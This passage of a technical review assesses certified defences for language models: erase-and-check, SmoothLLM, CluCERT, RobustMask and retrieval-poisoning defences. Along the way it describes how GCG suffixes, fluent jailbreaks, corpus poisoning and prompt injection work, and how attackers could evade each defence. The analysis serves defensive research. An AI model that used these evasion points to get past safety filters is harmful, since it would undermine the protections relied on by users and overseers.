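A faster version checks only a random sample of the remainders. When it sampled 30% of them, it caught over 90% of prompts with GCG additions at the end, because erasing part of the addition was often enough to expose the request. But if the attacker adds the full 20 tokens, only one remainder is certain to be free of them, and the sample includes it 30% of the time. An attacker who found an addition that still worked after partial erasure could therefore evade detection much more often.

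### One flag or a majority

Kumar and colleagues also prove that a majority vote over the same remainders could certify at most *d*/2 tokens added at the end, or 10 tokens when *d* is 20. The real limit is often lower because erasing half of a short harmful request can remove the part that makes it harmful, so many remainders count as "safe" votes even without an attack.

Deletion smoothing would also work poorly on prompts this short. To certify against 20 insertions by majority vote, it would have to delete at least 96.6% of the tokens, leaving on average about half a token of a 16-token request.

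A single flag is enough to label a prompt harmful because the guarantee covers only harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues argue that users have little reason to make harmless prompts look harmful. RS-Del uses the same asymmetry when it sets a lower voting threshold for malicious files. Monotonic malware detectors go further, because adding content to a file can never lower its maliciousness score.

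However, every remainder gives the filter another chance to raise a false alarm. For example, erasing the end of "How do I kill a frozen process on my laptop?" can leave "How do I kill". If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of texts and its mistakes were independent, 531 checks would flag 41% of harmless prompts. Mistakes on overlapping remainders are not independent, so the real rate should be lower.

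In tests with additions at the end of the prompt, erase-and-check passed at least 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the procedure erased blocks from anywhere in the prompt. DistilBERT did better, probably because its training data included harmless prompts with parts erased.

These harmless prompts were short, easy cases, such as a request to describe Marie Curie's life. DistilBERT's accuracy stayed at 98.3% as *d* rose from 10 to 30, but most prompts gained few extra checks, because a 14-token prompt has no blocks longer than 14 tokens to erase. Longer prompts could cause more false alarms. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, write that erase-and-check tends to refuse harmless requests.

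The certificate covers the filter's decision, not the language model's answer. If the filter misses the original request, as Llama 2 did 8% of the time, erase-and-check guarantees nothing, and the language model may or may not refuse. The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, because erasing text can't restore the original wording.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested such cases with 100 publicly circulating jailbreak prompts and six open-weight models. These prompts are fluent text, such as role-play, in which the harmful meaning runs through the whole prompt. Erasing more tokens did not change the attack success rate. This result is consistent with the proof, which assumes that the prompt contains a harmful request the filter would recognise once the added text is removed.

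### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

Gaussian noise is not defined for words (*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, 2026), so smoothing methods for prompts have to change the text itself. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each copy of a prompt. The language model answers every copy, and a separate judge decides whether each answer is harmful. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers that match the majority judgement. Unlike erase-and-check, it acts on the model's answers.

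The guarantee assumes that the added text is "*k*-unstable", meaning that the attack works if fewer than *k* of the text's characters change and fails otherwise. The proof then calculates how often random changes alter at least *k* of those characters.

In a prompt of 168 characters, 95 of which the attacker added, changing 10% alters 16 characters. If the attack fails after 8 changes, a randomly altered copy disables it with a probability of about 0.78, and a vote over 10 copies stops it about 99% of the time. If the attack can survive 16 changes, no copy disables it, so the vote never stops it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal theorem, which requires *k* to be no larger than the number of characters changed.

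This covers only additions that are fragile enough, and an attacker can search for less fragile ones, so it is not a certificate in the sense used for files or images.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the assumption fails even for known attacks. As they changed more characters, the attack success rate declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. In one case, their fitted curve still gave a success rate of about 10% after 10 changes. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once *k* characters have changed, and estimated ε from attacks on two models.

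That estimate averages over many attack strings, while the vote needs a limit for each string. In the paper's example, ε is 5%, *k* is 6 and SmoothLLM makes 10 copies, so the formula gives a success probability above 99.9%. But a 5% average could mean that one string in 20 survives every change and would therefore win every vote. The estimate also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the defence.

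Lin and colleagues add a second step that repairs each altered copy, for instance by correcting its spelling or paraphrasing it. They call the result a guaranteed defence. Their theorem requires the model to refuse each copy with a probability of at least

½ + √(log(1/ε) / 2*N*),

where *N* is the number of copies and ε is now the permitted chance that the vote fails. With 10 copies and ε = 5%, the model has to refuse about 89% of the altered copies. The theorem shows that voting makes a usually correct refusal more reliable, but it doesn't establish which attacks leave the refusal rate that high.

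In Robey and colleagues' experiments, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on two models, from 98% on one and 51% on the other. They also optimised attacks against an approximation of SmoothLLM with a usable gradient, but these did no better than ordinary attacks. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, and only halved its success rate on GPT-4. Pratap and colleagues found that changing characters could even raise the success rate of fluent jailbreaks.

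The changes also make ordinary questions harder to read. With 5% of the characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this loss. It returns the model's answer to the unchanged prompt unless every altered copy leads to a harmful answer. As described, this rule would let fragile attacks through, because the altered copies would lead to refusals and the user would then receive the answer to the intact attack. The reported protection is about the same as the standard version's, so the code may follow a different rule.

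### CluCERT and its synonyms

*CluCERT*, from December 2025, certifies a language model's answer against word substitutions. It uses a language model to pick the most important words and discards the rest. It then makes 1,000 copies, each with randomly chosen words replaced by synonyms. Finally, it groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group and takes a vote.

The proof relies on the counting argument from ablation, which works only if the copies of the original and altered texts are identical whenever every altered word is replaced. RanMASK's blanks ensure this, but synonyms do not, because each synonym depends on the word it replaces. If an attacker changes "friendly" to "hostile", copies of the original may contain "kind" while copies of the altered text contain "unfriendly". A single substitution can therefore affect every copy, so the certified radii are not valid.

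The other two steps also cause problems. Changing one word can alter which words the language model picks out as important, so one edit to the full text may become several edits to the shortened one. The altered text also has its own groups of copies, and the largest group may have a different meaning. The theorem about grouping assumes that grouping increases the winning label's share on the original text, and it doesn't bound what happens after an attack.

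With ChatGPT-3.5, the average reported radius was 1.58 words on SST2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, compared with 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 for RanMASK. Changing one word can change the correct answer to a maths problem, as when "five apples" becomes "six apples", and the same is true of film reviews. A positive radius may therefore mean that the model keeps its answer when it should change it.

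CluCERT's measured results don't depend on the proof. On AG News, the TextBugger attack succeeded 29.8% of the time against CluCERT and 47.1% against RanMASK, with a different language model as the base classifier. The abstract mentions jailbreak defence, but the reported experiments cover only text classification and maths problems. Even a corrected proof of this kind would not cover added text, because it compares texts of equal length.

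### RobustMask and search rankings

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies random masking to search results. It masks random words in many copies of a passage and averages the relevance scores that a ranking model gives the copies. The certificate is meant to show that an attacker cannot move any passage from outside the top *K* results into them by replacing up to *R* of its words.

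If scores lie between 0 and 1, replacing *R* words can raise a passage's average score by at most Δ, the share of copies that show at least one replaced word. The published bound multiplies Δ by two more factors. One is the probability of drawing any particular mask, which Δ already accounts for. For a 58-word passage with six words visible, that probability is about one in 40 million. By this formula, replacing all 58 words would barely change the score.

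With this factor, almost every query would pass the top-10 check, but Liu and colleagues report that only 58% did, so their experiments may have used a different formula. The other factor is the average score of the copies that show altered words. Liu and colleagues estimate it from unaltered text, an approach with the same flaw as RanMASK's shortcut.

They also report certifying over 20% of top-10 candidates against changes to as much as 30% of the text. The bound without the two extra factors doesn't support this. Replacing 17 words of the 58-word passage gives Δ = 0.89, even with 90% of the words masked, so the tenth result would have to outscore the eleventh by up to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

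The theorem covers only substitutions, but many ranking attacks add text. Liu and colleagues add words to the start of a passage, cut the same number from its end, and treat this as word replacement. But this shifts every remaining word, so these tests measure resistance to changes that the certificate doesn't cover.

The next table gives the share of attacks that moved a passage into the top 10 results on TREC DL 2019, a set of search queries. The published tables label these figures defence success rates, but the text describes them as attack success rates.

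| Attack | No defence | 30% masked | 60% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query words added to the passage | 92.9% | 64.3% | 33.3% | 11.9% |
| Other optimised text added | 51.2% | 31.7% | 22.0% | 9.8% |
| Words replaced (PRADA) | 78.6% | 38.1% | 33.3% | 23.8% |

Masking helped against all three attacks, although the percentages appear to come from samples of only about 42 queries. It had little effect on ordinary searches. On MS MARCO, a larger set of queries, masking 60% of the words lowered a score for how high the first relevant result appears from 34.3 to 34.1.

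### Poisoned documents and prompt injection

Many chatbots now search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to the language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) describes how an attacker can displace legitimate sources by publishing a page that resembles a likely question. In a prompt injection, the page also contains instructions that the model may follow as if they came from the user.

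One way to certify such a system is to count documents instead of words. *SMSR* (2026) adapts ablation to an AI agent's stored memories and assumes that the attacker controls a limited number of the entries the agent might retrieve, so the length of a malicious entry makes no difference. Suppose there are 20 candidate entries, two of them malicious, and each copy of the input contains three entries. The attacker can influence 28% of the copies, so the top answer must lead by more than 57 percentage points to be certified. The vote also needs a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers agree, much as object detectors need a rule for matching boxes.

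*RAGSentinel* (2026) also counts the poisoned documents among those retrieved, and passes only a trusted context to the model. Such a count is a weak limit when attackers can publish many pages cheaply. A guarantee can also fail to apply at practical settings. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for robustness, but in one set of calculations no combination of the two parameters, each up to 15, meets it. The defence may still work at those settings, but this condition doesn't guarantee it.

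*Rapid Poison* (2026) describes guaranteed robustness to prompt injection in general as an open problem. Most defences therefore rely on testing, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises researchers for testing against fixed sets of old attacks instead of strong adaptive ones.

*Heads of Security* (2026) presents an uncertified defence that changes how a language model distributes its attention between trusted and untrusted text. On fixed attacks against AI agents, it performed about as well as SecAlign, an earlier defence, but an adaptive attack succeeded 85% of the time against SecAlign and 10% against the new defence. The adaptive attack succeeded 97% of the time against a model with neither defence.
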